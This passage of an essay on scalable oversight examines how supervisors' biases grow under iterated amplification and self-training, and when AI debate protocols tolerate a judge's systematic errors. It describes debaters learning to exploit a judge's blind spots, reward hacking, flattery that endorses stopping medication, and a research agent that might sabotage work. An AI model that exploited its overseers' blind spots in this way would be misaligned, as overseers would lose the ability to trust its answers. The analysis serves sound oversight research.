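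Real networks don't calculate odds like this, and their training may end before they learn a rare exception. But the calculation shows why, when an error is simple and the student sees it often, a prior preference for the truth only delays the problem. The essay *weak to strong generalization* similarly argues from a Bayesian perspective that a sufficiently strong student will eventually learn a very weak supervisor's errors. Training would reward the student for giving the supervisor's answer even if the student knew the right answer and understood that the supervisor had a blind spot.

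Some evidence suggests that reward models pick up systematic biases. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models and language models acting as evaluators on pairs of answers that isolate one feature at a time. The models preferred the more structured answer 89.5% of the time and the wordier one 60.1% of the time, and their preferences about jargon and vagueness were miscalibrated relative to people's in over half of cases. So these models can turn a feature that merely tends to accompany good answers into a preference stronger than people have.

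Small biases can enter the same way. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that shared working conditions push raters' choices in a consistent direction on certain prompts. In the standard model, the difference between two answers' rewards equals the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one to the other. If a shared condition moves the preference between two equally good answers from 50% to 53%, an exact fit gives the favoured answer a reward about 0.12 higher, however many raters take part. This argument rests on the model and doesn't show how common such shifts are.

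On some tasks, the most common label may be wrong. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues this about AI safety research that is hard to judge, where a person's approval doesn't indicate that the work is correct.

### Hidden inputs and checked labels

Charikar and colleagues' result suggests that one remedy is to withhold whatever triggers the error from the student. A student that never sees the brochure can't learn how it affects the official. This fails when the student needs that information to answer. A student can't compare a tram with a bus without knowing which is which, so it can still learn a fondness for trams.

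The other remedy is to check some labels against ground truth. A random sample of twenty stops includes at least one market stop 88% of the time, and checking any market stop reveals the biased supervisor's error there. If a blind spot covers one case in a thousand, it takes about 3,000 random checks to have a 95% chance of finding it. Li and Cai show that clean labels can also determine which supervisors a student should learn from, and that the number needed depends on how much uncertainty the unlabelled data leave.

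Such checks don't help with errors in values. An official who gives no weight to evicted tenants would approve every label, so the corrections would have to come from people who do give them weight.

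## What repeated rounds of amplification and distillation do to a bias

In iterated amplification, the model distilled in one round becomes the overseer's assistant in the next. The city official's later answers depend on subanswers from a model that has already learned some of the official's mistakes. Over many rounds, a bias can fade, level off or keep growing.

### A simple recurrence

Suppose each round passes on a share *a* of the existing bias and adds a new bias *c*. (This *a* is unrelated to the gain *a* in Nguyen's formula.) If b(t) is the bias after round t, then

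b(t + 1) = *a* · b(t) + *c*.

The formula is only an illustration, since nobody has measured *a* and *c* for a real scheme, and they probably change from round to round. With no bias at the start and a new bias of 1 million euros per round, it gives these results in millions:

| Round | *a* = 0.8 | *a* = 1 | *a* = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 5 | 6.1 |
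| 10 | 4.5 | 10 | 15.9 |
| 20 | 4.9 | 20 | 57.3 |
| Limit | 5 | none | none |

When *a* is below 1, the bias approaches *c*/(1 − *a*), which is 5 million at *a* = 0.8 but 100 million at *a* = 0.99. When *a* is 1, the bias grows by the same amount each round, and when *a* is above 1, it grows by a larger amount each round.

Each round multiplies the starting bias by *a*. If the official's first answers were 25 million too high, ten rounds would shrink that bias to 2.7 million at *a* = 0.8 and raise it to 65 million at *a* = 1.1. With *a* below 1, the starting bias becomes negligible after enough rounds, leaving only the bias that the rounds themselves add.

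### What sets *a* and *c*

Fresh human judgment can hold a bias steady or make it grow, depending on how it enters the round. Suppose the official gives 70% weight to the subanswers and 30% to an independent look at the evidence, which comes out 25 million too high. Then *a* is 0.7, *c* is 0.3 × 25 = 7.5, and the bias settles at 7.5/0.3, or 25 million. Any other positive weight on the independent look leads to the same limit, so the scheme ends up exactly as biased as the official alone.

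But suppose the official accepts the subanswers in full, then adds 5 million because the remaining doubts always seem to favour the tram. Now *a* is 1 and *c* is 5, so the bias reaches 50 million after ten rounds. The same fondness for trams does more damage when the official adjusts an inherited estimate than when the official makes a new one.

Outside data lowers both *a* and *c*. If a share q of the training answers comes from ground truth and the student learns the average, each is multiplied by 1 − q. With *a* = 1.1 and *c* = 1, correct answers to 20% of the questions would make the bias level off at 6.7 million. Correct answers to 5% would only slow its growth, since stopping it takes more than about 9%. The correct answers also have to cover the questions the official gets wrong. Passenger counts from bus lines won't correct a bias about trams if the student can tell the two apart.

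Developers also choose which model to train in each round. If they continue training the latest model, a bias can persist in its weights as well as in the answers it produces. If they restart from the original base model, only the answers carry the bias forward. But each restart brings back the base model's own biases, which become part of *c*.

### Chains of learners

Researchers who study language and culture call a similar process iterated learning, in which people learn something from others who learned it the same way. *Iterated Learning* (Smith, 2025) traces experiments on it back to the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who in 1932 asked people to reproduce a story or picture from memory and gave each reproduction to the next person in a chain.

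*Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) analyses chains of learners who follow Bayes's rule. Each learner starts with a prior, meaning the probability they give each hypothesis before seeing any data. They update it on examples from the previous learner, pick a hypothesis at random in proportion to its updated probability, and use it to produce examples for the next learner. Over many rounds, the probability that a learner picks a given hypothesis converges to its prior probability, regardless of the data that started the chain. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *A Bayesian View of Language Evolution by Iterated Learning*, also reports this result.

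A small example shows why. Suppose a series of officials each adopt one of two theories: new tram passengers used to drive, or they used to take the bus. All of them start out giving the car theory a 70% chance. Each official reads two survey results from the previous one, and each result supports the theory that the previous official held with probability 0.8. Two results in favour of cars raise the probability of the car theory to 97%, two in favour of buses lower it to 13%, and one of each leaves it at 70%. If p(t) is the probability that official number t adopts the car theory, then

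p(t + 1) = 0.51 · p(t) + 0.34.

If the first official holds the bus theory, the next three adopt the car theory with probabilities of 34%, 52% and 61%. If the first official holds the car theory, the probabilities are 85%, 78% and 74%. Both chains follow the earlier recurrence and approach its limit of 70%, even if the bus theory is true, because the survey results come from the previous official's theory, not from actual passengers.

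If officials always adopt the likelier theory instead of picking at random, they exaggerate the prior, and a slight shared leaning can grow until nearly all of them agree. In the same example, they end up with the car theory 90% of the time.

In amplification, carefully checking the labels in the first round may not protect later rounds. How long those labels have an influence depends on how much the learners have to learn. An abstract in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography reports that for a Bayesian learner with n yes-or-no settings, convergence takes on the order of n log n generations. A model with many separate dispositions could therefore keep traces of good starting labels for a long time.

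Real chains rarely meet all the conditions of the theorem. Smith writes that the outcome generally reflects the learners' priors but mirrors them exactly only in restricted cases. People also need to communicate, which favours expressive languages as well as easily learned ones. Most models and experiments assume that all learners have the same biases, which is unrealistic for human societies but quite accurate for copies of one overseer. What happens in mixed groups is still an open question.

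### Language models that learn from themselves

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, argue that language models resemble Bayesian learners closely enough for the theory to apply. Their theorem predicts that a chain of learners who always choose the most likely hypothesis ends with near certainty about a single hypothesis at a peak of the prior. This is best taken as a tendency, since the officials in the example stop at 90%. An unrepresentative pair of survey results occasionally leads one of them back to the rarer theory.

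The researchers tested the idea on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral 8x7B. A model saw examples of which objects switched on a light, stated a rule, and wrote new examples for the next copy to work out the rule from. To plant a bias, the researchers renamed one object "screen" and added an instruction to turn off the screen after the experiment. The instruction had nothing to do with the light, but it made the models favour rules that listed the screen as "off". Over the generations, the models became nearly certain of one rule. When the starting examples gave only weak evidence, the probability of "off" approached one at five of the six bias strengths tested.

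Checking each generation's rule made the rules more accurate but did not remove the bias. An older version of GPT-3.5 ended with rules that fitted an average of 4.8 of the eight original examples without a check, 7.0 when the model checked its own rule, and 7.7 when an external program tested it. Yet 80% of the chains with the external program ended with the screen off, compared with 70% of those without any check. The eight examples fitted both a rule with the screen off and another without it, so the program could not reject either. The bias happened to help because Ren and colleagues had made "off" the right answer, but the program would also have accepted "off" if it had been wrong.

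Ren and colleagues also trained Llama-2-7B over repeated rounds of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones. In each round, another model ranked the answers by helpfulness. The answers became much longer than those from a training method that didn't repeat the cycle. Instructing the ranking model to favour concise answers limited their length and kept them helpful, but too strict an instruction made them less helpful. Developers can only add such an instruction if they know about the bias, and Ren and colleagues concede that some biases will stay hidden and grow.

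A bias can also grow without training. In self-refinement, a model repeatedly criticises and revises its own answer. *Pride and Prejudice* (2024) measures self-bias as the gap between the score a model gives its own work and the work's actual quality. In tests of translation, constrained writing and mathematics, the gap widened with more rounds, including across ten rounds of constrained writing by GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and Gemini. The models' scores for their own work rose much faster than its quality.

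### People who take biased judgments at face value

*Resampling reduces bias amplification in experimental social networks* (Hardy, Thompson and colleagues, 2023) tested people instead of models. Participants saw 100 blue and green dots for one second and judged which colour was more common. They earned money for correct answers, and some were also paid for every dot of one colour, whatever they answered. The extra payment gave them no reason to change their judgment, but it biased them towards seeing more of that colour.

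In the first experiment, 2,400 people worked either alone or in networks of successive groups of eight. Those in a network saw how the previous group had judged the same picture. People with the extra payment chose the paying colour 56.2% of the time alone and 61.8% of the time in a network. Their accuracy was also higher in a network, at 64.6% compared with 60.8% alone, but the gain was concentrated on pictures where the paying colour was correct. A developer who measured only average accuracy would have thought the network was a clear improvement.

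The researchers explain this with a model in which people treat earlier judgments as honest evidence and don't allow for the bias behind them. Each person then adds their own bias to other people's. In the recurrence, the judgments a person sees determine *a*, and the person's own bias is *c*. If the bias, measured in log odds, had levelled off, the percentages in the first experiment would imply that *a* was roughly 0.5. The bias would then almost double but not grow without limit.

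In a second experiment, the researchers changed which judgments people saw. Their resampling method estimates each person's bias and gives more weight to answers that are unusual for that person and closer to the views of the wider population, such as "blue" from someone who nearly always says "green". People chose the paying colour 54.0% of the time alone, 56.7% in an ordinary network and 54.5% with resampling. Their accuracy was 57.4%, 63.0% and 62.1%, so resampling removed most of the bias the network added and kept most of the gain in accuracy. By the same rough calculation, it cut *a* from 0.4 to 0.1.

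Resampling is attractive for amplification because it doesn't need ground truth. But it worked here because half of the networks earned money for green dots and half for blue, so the wider population was nearly balanced. If everyone in the population is a copy of an official who loves trams, adjusting their answers to match that population changes nothing, so a developer would need judges with different biases. The researchers also expect the method to work less well on complex topics that involve people's identities.

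An official could also correct the copies' answers for a known bias, but this doesn't help with biases the official doesn't know about.

### Two experiments with apparently opposite results

Two papers from May 2026 seem to disagree about whether self-training makes biases grow. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, found that biases usually persist or fade. ("Idempotent" means that repeating an operation changes nothing further.) Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, found steady growth. Their set-ups differ in several ways:

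| | Roe and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Traits that the researchers implanted | Tendencies that the models already had |
| Models | Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, up to 70 billion parameters | LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B |
| Data per round | Usually dozens to 1,000 examples | 50,000 passages |
| Rounds | Up to at least 20 | 10 |
| Start of each round | The original model, except in tests of continual training | The original model |
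| Main result | Traits persist or fade, except under continual preference training | Existing tendencies grow |

Roe and colleagues implanted seven traits in models, including flattery, superstitious optimism and contempt for humanity. They trained each new model on its predecessor's output and had GPT-4o-mini score the trait on a scale from 1 to 100. A run counted as amplification if the score rose at least 15 points above its starting level in the fourth round or later. Amplification occurred in 12 of the 270 runs in which models learned from free-form documents.

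Amplification was just as fragile when models learned from answers to users. Superstitious optimism grew in some runs that started with 24 examples of the trait, but with 26 examples it fell almost to zero by the sixth round. The researchers then repeated cases where a trait had grown, changing only the random seeds. The trait grew again in 43 of 170 runs that reused the same first model, and in 1 of 170 runs when they retrained that model too. Larger datasets kept traits stable for at least 20 rounds but did not make them grow.

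Continual preference training was the exception. In these runs on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, each round started from the latest model and used DPO to favour that model's answers over the original model's, which pushed it further from the original. Mystical language increased strongly, contempt for humanity moderately, and harmful advice very little. Traits also grew when the rejected answers came from a more recent model, but mostly stopped growing when each round restarted from the original model.

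Roe and colleagues recommend limiting continual training, but their results suggest that continual training alone doesn't make a bias grow. When they trained one model continually on its own documents, without any preference step, its bias did not grow. A bias seems to grow only when the weights carry over between rounds and the training signal keeps pushing the model in the same direction.

Extreme traits often made the models incoherent, which would make the problem easy to notice. One superstitious model eventually wrote almost nothing but lucky emojis. Under continual DPO, however, coherence scores stayed fairly high while sentences became much shorter. Some models with amplified flattery also stayed fluent while praising users for plans such as stopping their medication.

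Guo and colleagues studied tendencies that no one had implanted, such as a preference for regular verb forms. On their measure, the share of regular forms in text by LLaMA-2-7B rose over ten rounds from 0.62 to 0.87 in English, from 0.48 to 0.70 in German, and from 0.71 to 0.91 in Turkish. Mistral-7B showed the same pattern. The effect size for the rise in regularity, Hedges' g, was 4.27, meaning that the change was more than four times the standard deviation. However, each condition had only five runs, and g mostly reflects how consistent the runs were. The change from 0.62 to 0.87 is a better measure of how much the language changed.

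Rare sentence constructions kept 32% of their original entropy (a measure of diversity), while the most common kept 88% (g = 3.08). A measure of how consistently similar meanings received similar sentence structures rose from 0.41 to 0.47, then fell to 0.31 (g = 1.87). In a second chain, which started with artificially regular text, this measure began at 0.52 and ended at 0.33. The two chains finished close together despite their different starts, as iterated learning predicts.

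The origin of the bias explains the two papers' disagreement better than restarting does, since both restarted from the original model in their main experiments. The original model doesn't have an implanted trait, so each restart removes it and only the training examples can bring it back. For that trait, *c* is near zero and *a* is usually no more than 1. A preference for regular verbs is already in the original model, so each restart brings it back and adds to *c*. Iterated learning predicts both results, since a chain gradually loses what it started with and moves towards the preferences its learners already have.

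This explanation fits the main results, but it isn't proven. Guo and colleagues generated text at a temperature of 0.8, which makes common forms even more common. If a model used one form 60% of the time and each successor exactly matched the frequencies in its predecessor's text, this setting alone would raise the share to about 98% in ten rounds. It may explain some of the lost variety, but not why irregular verbs became regular when the irregular form was more common. The 15-point threshold that Roe and colleagues used could also miss slow growth that a count of verb forms would detect.

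Holistic AI's *Bias Amplification* reports that GPT-2 became more politically skewed, especially to the right, with every cycle of training. The researchers tried three remedies, and the bias grew under all of them, even when they prevented the general loss of quality known as model collapse. A model's text can therefore stay varied and fluent while its biases grow.

Selecting the training text can slow the growth. When Guo and colleagues kept only the 70% of passages that a separate language model rated highest on tasks such as question answering, English regularity rose to 0.71 instead of 0.87. Discarding 30% at random did not help preserve the consistency of sentence structures, whereas the quality filter kept that measure at 0.48. But the filter tested whether passages conveyed information coherently, and a passage can do that while leaving out the tenants.

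### How much this applies to iterated amplification

Most of these chains have no amplification step. The models learn from single answers to similar questions in every round, and nobody breaks a harder question into parts. The networks of people come closer to amplification, since each person combines eight earlier judgments, but all eight are about the same picture. In iterated amplification, a person combines answers to different subquestions, and the questions get harder over time.

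Unlike self-training, the scheme includes a person who makes fresh judgments in every round and may notice and correct a tendency that comes only from the base model, such as overusing a common phrase. Human involvement therefore lowers *a* for the model's errors, but it adds to *c* for the person's own errors, because the person brings the same biases every time. For example, an official who gives evicted tenants no weight will do so in every round. This particular error can't grow, because the weight is already zero, but further rounds won't reduce it.

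The strength of the anchor depends on how often a real person takes part, because H′, the model of the person, generates most of the training data. If developers stopped collecting new human decompositions, later rounds would look much more like self-training.

The scheme trains its model X continually, but X learns to imitate answers and isn't rewarded for moving away from an earlier version of itself. Tests by Roe and colleagues suggest that imitation is less likely to make a trait grow, so X may not belong in the risky group despite its continual training. However, they did not test a case like this one, where the assistant's answers also shape the next set of labels through a person who trusts them. If that person makes a small adjustment in the same direction each time, the bias can grow even if every model copies its labels perfectly.

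The way a question is split also affects *a*. Adding up cost estimates passes on a shared bias in full, while comparing them with the final bills of similar projects passes on much less of it. The copies have to repeat that comparison in every round, because one careful round only reduces the bias that the next round starts with.

Developers could estimate *a* by running the scheme on questions with known answers. If b₀, b₁ and b₂ are the biases at the start and after one and two rounds, then *a* = (b₂ − b₁)/(b₁ − b₀). The measurements have to be very precise, because the biases for *a* = 0.8 and *a* = 1.1 in the table differ by only 0.3 million after two rounds. The difference would be easier to see in later rounds, and exceeds 11 million after ten, but later rounds also involve harder questions, fewer of which have known answers.

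## When debate theory tolerates a judge's systematic errors

In iterated amplification, nobody gains by exposing the overseer's mistakes, but in debate, an opponent does. Irving, Christiano and Amodei claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. This is plausible because a liar has to defend every part of a false story, while the opponent only has to find one flaw in it. Theorists have since worked out conditions under which the honest side wins, but their proofs usually assume an accurate judge.

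### What a refutation needs from the judge

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as a flaw. Suppose Alice says that most tram passengers used to drive, and Bob produces a survey showing that most of them used to take the bus. An official who has always assumed that trams replace cars may decide that the survey must be wrong, in which case Bob loses even though he refuted the lie with little effort.

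Suppose a judge accepts a sound refutation of a false answer with probability s, and a bogus refutation of a true answer with probability f. A true answer then wins with probability 1 − f and a false one with probability 1 − s, so debaters win more often with true answers as long as s is greater than f. A judge who gets one debate in five wrong at random has s = 0.8 and f = 0.2. True answers win 80% of the time and false ones 20%, so training still pushes the debaters towards honesty, but more slowly than with a perfect judge.

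In a blind spot, such as questions about trams, s might be 0.3 and f 0.6, so false answers win 70% of the time and true ones 40%. The judge may still be accurate on average, but debaters can recognize questions about trams and learn to lie only on those.

### When the judge can check every fact

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied a deliberately simple game. The world is a list of features, such as the pixels of an image, and the question is about a quantity that depends on them. Alice and Bob each give an answer, then take turns revealing one feature at a time, N features each. The judge can test one claim about a feature, so a debater gains nothing from a false claim that the opponent can point out. The judge then forms a belief from the revealed features, and the answer closer to that belief wins.

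If each debater has at least as many turns as there are features that determine the answer, the true answer wins, because either debater can reveal all of those features without the other's help. With fewer turns, the debate can fail. Suppose a stairwell light has three switches, and flipping any of them turns the light on or off. If each debater has only two turns and one of them spends both on irrelevant features, the judge learns the position of two switches and still thinks the light is as likely to be on as off. The best answer for both debaters is then "fifty-fifty", although both know whether the light is on.

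That answer is best because the debaters are trying to match the judge's final belief. In this model, the belief can differ from the truth only if a relevant feature stays hidden, since the judge knows how the features combine and updates perfectly on everything revealed. Suppose the judge is instead the official who does not care about evicted tenants. The tram line brings other people 100 million euros a year and costs the tenants 30 million. The official accepts both figures when the debaters reveal them, but still concludes that the line is worth 100 million. A debater who answers 100 beats one who gives the right answer, 70. A longer debate wouldn't help, because the official already has all the relevant information.

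### The computation that a debate replaces

Later theory treats debate as a shortcut for a much larger computation. In that computation, a human, or a model of one, judges the end of every branch in a tree of all possible arguments and counterarguments. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) calls this computation M and hypothesises that it would produce correct answers, although it is too large to run. A debate follows only one branch, but if both sides play well, the winner should be the side that would win if the whole tree were explored.

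The mathematical results describe how large a computation a debate can replace. If both debaters have unlimited computing power and can cross-examine each other, a judge who works in polynomial time, which grows only moderately with the size of the question, can settle any problem in NEXP. This class includes problems whose solutions take exponentially long even to check. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises a result from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, in which the honest debater needs only polynomial computation and exponential resources give the dishonest one no advantage.

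These results show that a debate can reach the same answer as M, but not that the answer is right. If H is the human who judges the ends of the branches, M(H) can contain H's mistakes, and a perfect debate will reproduce them. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) explains that M can overcome random errors by querying H enough times. To avoid a systematic error, M has to query H with different questions.

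### Letting the critic overwrite answers

Irving thinks this is a lot to ask of M and proposes changing the debate instead. He assumes that the human is usually right, but that nobody designing the debate knows where the exceptions are. The protocol works like this:

1. Developers choose a distribution μ, which describes how often each question comes up. They assume that the human is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from it.
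2. Alice tries to convince the judge that a statement is true, and Bob tries to defeat it.
3. Bob marks a set of questions, which together may make up at most a fraction ε of μ.
4. Whenever the debate needs the human's answer to a marked question, Bob can replace it with any answer he likes.

When both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that survives an ε-fraction of errors, wherever Bob places them.

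Suppose μ consists of 200 equally common questions and ε is 1%, so Bob may overwrite two answers. Alice claims that at least three of five comparable tram lines each carry more than 20,000 passengers a day, and the official judges each line separately.

| Lines really above 20,000 | Official's count | Count after Bob's changes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3 | Alice wins with a true claim |
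| 4 | 4 | 2 | Alice loses with a true claim |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | Alice loses with a false claim |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | Alice wins with a false claim |

In the third row, the official is wrong about two lines. Alice would win an ordinary debate, but Bob marks those two questions and supplies the right answers. Bob can do this whenever the official's errors make up no more than ε of μ, and the debate then proceeds as if the judge were perfect. Bob has to know where the errors are, but the developers don't. In the last row, the official is wrong on three of 200 questions, or 1.5%, which exceeds the ε limit, and the false claim is accepted.

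In the second row, the official is right about every line but gives the same count as in the third row. The drawback is that Bob can defeat a true claim by inventing errors, and Alice can win only if she has more evidence than she would otherwise need.

If all hundred steps of a proof have to be right, Bob can defeat it by overwriting one. To withstand two overwrites, Alice would have to support each step with five questions and take the majority answer, for a total of 500 questions. The extra questions also need separate evidence, because if the official answers all five from the same misread table, one mistake produces five errors. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that debate has no good way to combine correlated evidence.

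A systematic error that affects many questions requires a large ε. If the official mistakes weekday figures for weekly averages on every tram line, and such questions make up 5% of μ, ε must be at least 5%. Bob can then overwrite ten answers, including all five in the example, so Alice can't win with tram passenger counts and has to find another kind of evidence, such as ticket revenue.

The protocol can also handle an error in values, provided there is a right answer for Bob to supply. Suppose the official gives the evicted tenants no weight, and Bob can overwrite that answer so that they count in full. The line is then worth 100 million a year if Bob leaves the answer alone, or 70 million if he overwrites it. Alice can still win by claiming that it is worth more than 60 million, but not by claiming more than 80 million.

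### Everyday questions and the questions debaters reach

The guarantee depends on the choice of μ. Irving distinguishes the questions people normally encounter from those that trained debaters put to the judge at the end of a debate. Suppose the official is wrong only about compound growth, and 1% of everyday questions involve it. If trained debaters end half their debates on compound growth, half of the deciding answers are wrong, although the official would still get only 1% of questions wrong on a test of everyday questions. More generally, if debaters can make any question up to K times as common as normal, the error rate can rise from ε to Kε, as it does in this example with K = 50.

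Developers can watch the debaters to learn which questions they reach, but may not know the everyday distribution. Suppose they measure the official's error rate on everyday questions and apply the resulting 1% limit to the questions that debates reach. Bob can mark only 1% of those questions, but the official is wrong on half of them, so the guarantee fails.

Applying Bob's limit to everyday questions works better against lies, because Bob can then mark every question about compound growth. But debates on unusual subjects may reach questions that people almost never come across. Bob can mark nearly all of these without reaching his limit, so Alice loses even if she is right.

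The developers could also measure the official's error rate on the questions that debates reach, so that both figures cover the same distribution. But further training changes which questions debates reach. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), debate training by default teaches players to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* similarly predicts that when AI systems do alignment research, training pressure will concentrate their mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them.

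### How Bob could mark the questions

The set of marked questions is far too large for Bob to write down, so Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, after Bob has seen the question under debate. Whenever the debate needs an answer from the human, Cliff decides whether to reject it. The developers reset Cliff each time so that earlier decisions can't influence later ones. Before the debate begins, they test Cliff on questions drawn from μ. If the limit is 1%, Cliff should reject about 10 of 1,000 sampled questions, and would reject about 20 if the marked set were twice as large as allowed.

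But Cliff may have to work out a great deal in advance. Irving suggests building Cliff up gradually as the debate moves down the tree, but he isn't sure how, because questions in different parts of the tree can overlap.

Realistic limits on computing power also restrict Bob to marking sets that have an efficient description. This may be a smaller problem for systematic errors than for scattered ones, since many blind spots, such as "passenger figures for trams", are easy to describe.

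### Wei Dai's objections

In a comment on Irving's post, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked how anyone could decide what ε should be. Measuring an error rate requires correct answers, and many of the questions developers would want to ask have none.

Irving offered two ways to find a value for ε. Sometimes a team with more expertise and time can give more accurate answers than the official. If the developers know μ, they can get some idea of ε by comparing the official's answers with the team's. Alternatively, they could raise ε until the system stops making progress on its task, then lower it a little, though Irving conceded that this option "isn't amazing".

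The comparison with a team misses errors the team shares with the official. If the team correctly disagrees with the official on 3% of questions, and both are wrong on another 5%, the developers will estimate ε at 3% instead of 8%. The other approach doesn't measure the official's errors at all. If progress stops at an ε of 2%, the developers will choose a value just below that, whether the official is wrong on 1% of questions or 10%.

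Wei Dai's other objection is that Bob can use his whole allowance of changed answers on the one question under debate. Wei Dai imagines replacing the human with an oracle that can determine whether any computer program will eventually stop. Alice and Bob debate one program. Only a tiny fraction of all programs is relevant to it, so Bob can overwrite every relevant answer. Alice then loses unless she can prove her claim without the oracle.

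The tram example avoids this problem only because it has 200 questions. With a million equally common questions and an ε of 1%, Bob could overwrite 10,000 answers, which is probably more than bear on any one tram line. Alice would then lose every debate about that line, however good her evidence.

Wei Dai assumed that Bob sees the question before choosing which answers to mark, and asked whether that was right. The assumption holds in the version with Cliff, since the developers save the copy after the question arrives. Irving's reply did not address this objection.

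If Bob had to choose before seeing the question, he could no longer concentrate on one tram line. But he would choose whichever answers won him the most debates overall, and these might not be the ones the official gets wrong. Developers could instead limit how many answers Bob may overwrite in a single debate. They would then have to assume that the official's errors don't cluster around one subject, even though systematic errors tend to cluster that way.

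Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, argued that explaining people's errors requires a much more complex theory. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or manipulated, and manipulation pushes their mistakes in a particular direction. In Irving's model, the human's answer depends only on the question and chance. Developers could treat each way of presenting a question as a separate question, but the presentations that debaters invent would then almost never appear in the everyday distribution.

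### Flaws that nobody can find

Even with a perfect judge, a debate can fail if a debater uses an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither debater can feasibly locate. Suppose Alice supports a false cost estimate with a 1,000-step calculation. Bob knows the result is wrong because it contradicts the city's accounts, but he can't find the faulty step, and a random guess has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. In ordinary debate, a debater who can't identify a flaw in the opponent's argument loses. According to Buhl and colleagues, a dishonest debater can use obfuscated arguments to force a draw.

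Prover-estimator debate, a protocol from 2025, is designed to make such arguments lose. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, assigns each one a probability. A simplified calculation without the protocol's scoring rules shows why probabilities might help. If Bob gives each of 1,000 independent subclaims a 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is only about 37%. Bob can therefore doubt the conclusion without knowing where the flaw is.

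But at 99.95% per step, the chance that all the steps are right rises to 61%, and Bob may be unable to tell 99.9% from 99.95%. The protocol therefore needs questions to be stable, so that small changes in the probabilities don't change the result, and it returns no answer when they aren't. This is safe, but Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol won't be very useful if a large share of the relevant questions are unstable.

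The protocol deals with the debaters' limitations and doesn't correct the judge's errors. If the official wrongly believes that tram passengers used to drive, an estimator trained on the official's verdicts will presumably learn to give that claim a high probability.

A judge can be right about every subclaim and still accept a bad argument. Alice might call a tram stop "accessible" in one subclaim because most residents live within 500 metres, and in another because it has no stairs. Both subclaims are true, but a judge who sees them separately won't notice that the meaning has changed. Cross-examination can prevent this trick, but prover-estimator debate doesn't. Buhl and colleagues hope that a future protocol will combine both methods.

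### Systematic error in the debate safety case

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a given setting. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. They call the agent honest when its answers are correct. The case would need evidence that training has taught the agent to debate well, that debating well makes it mostly honest, that it stays honest after deployment, and that the remaining errors can't cause unacceptable harm.

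Human error matters for the step from good debating to honesty, which requires M's answers to be mostly true. The human judges' systematic errors must therefore be limited, and the model that simulates the judges must add few errors of its own. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out during training.

They suggest estimating the systematic errors through trial debates in fields such as mathematics, where developers can compare human judgments with ground truth. They acknowledge that the results may not carry over to fields without ground truth, that judges may have biases nobody has thought to look for, and that it is hard to say how small the systematic error must be. They expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case. They also suggest letting debaters block claims that people are likely to misjudge, which resembles Irving's protocol.

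The case avoids errors about values by excluding questions that involve value judgments. The agent works only on conceptual and empirical questions about AI research, where Buhl and colleagues expect moral and emotional biases to matter less. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, also lists biased judgment and contested values as separate bottlenecks in human supervision.

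Several of the safeguards rely on the same judge. A paper the agent writes has to win several debates in a row before anyone uses it. If a false paper has an independent 30% chance of fooling the judge in each debate, it will pass ten debates about six times in a million. But if its flaw lies in a blind spot and fools the judge 95% of the time, it will pass all ten about 60% of the time. The agent also keeps training after deployment, which should stop its behaviour from drifting but won't correct a bias the judge has had from the start.

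The main protection against errors the judge misses is to require a setting that can withstand them. Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error causes as much harm as possible. If the agent takes 10,000 actions between rounds of training and at most 1% of them are bad, then 100 bad actions, even coordinated ones, must not cause a disaster. But the judge's blind spots can raise that percentage, and at 5% the setting would have to withstand 500 bad actions.

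### Debate by jury

Developers could also use several judges instead of one. In a talk in Cambridge, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026) argued that debaters can steer a debate towards the judge's blind spots and proposed juries of human judges as a partial remedy. He expects juries to help if the jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, but warns that combining their verdicts can amplify a bias they share.

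Voudouris and colleagues also make a theoretical case for juries in a 2026 paper on judge hacking, where a debater wins the judge's approval by exploiting the judge's errors rather than by being right. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the paper shows that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and that diverse juries may reduce this risk.

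A jury in a debate has a harder job than a panel that votes on a fixed list of questions, because a dishonest debater can look for the jury's worst subject. Suppose the debater can steer the debate to any of 100 subjects, and each juror has a blind spot on a tenth of them on average. The debater needs only one subject on which most of the jurors are blind. This table shows how often such a subject exists:

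| Jurors | All blind spots independent | 1% chance per subject that everyone is blind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 58% | 81% |
| 11 | 3% | 64% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 63% |

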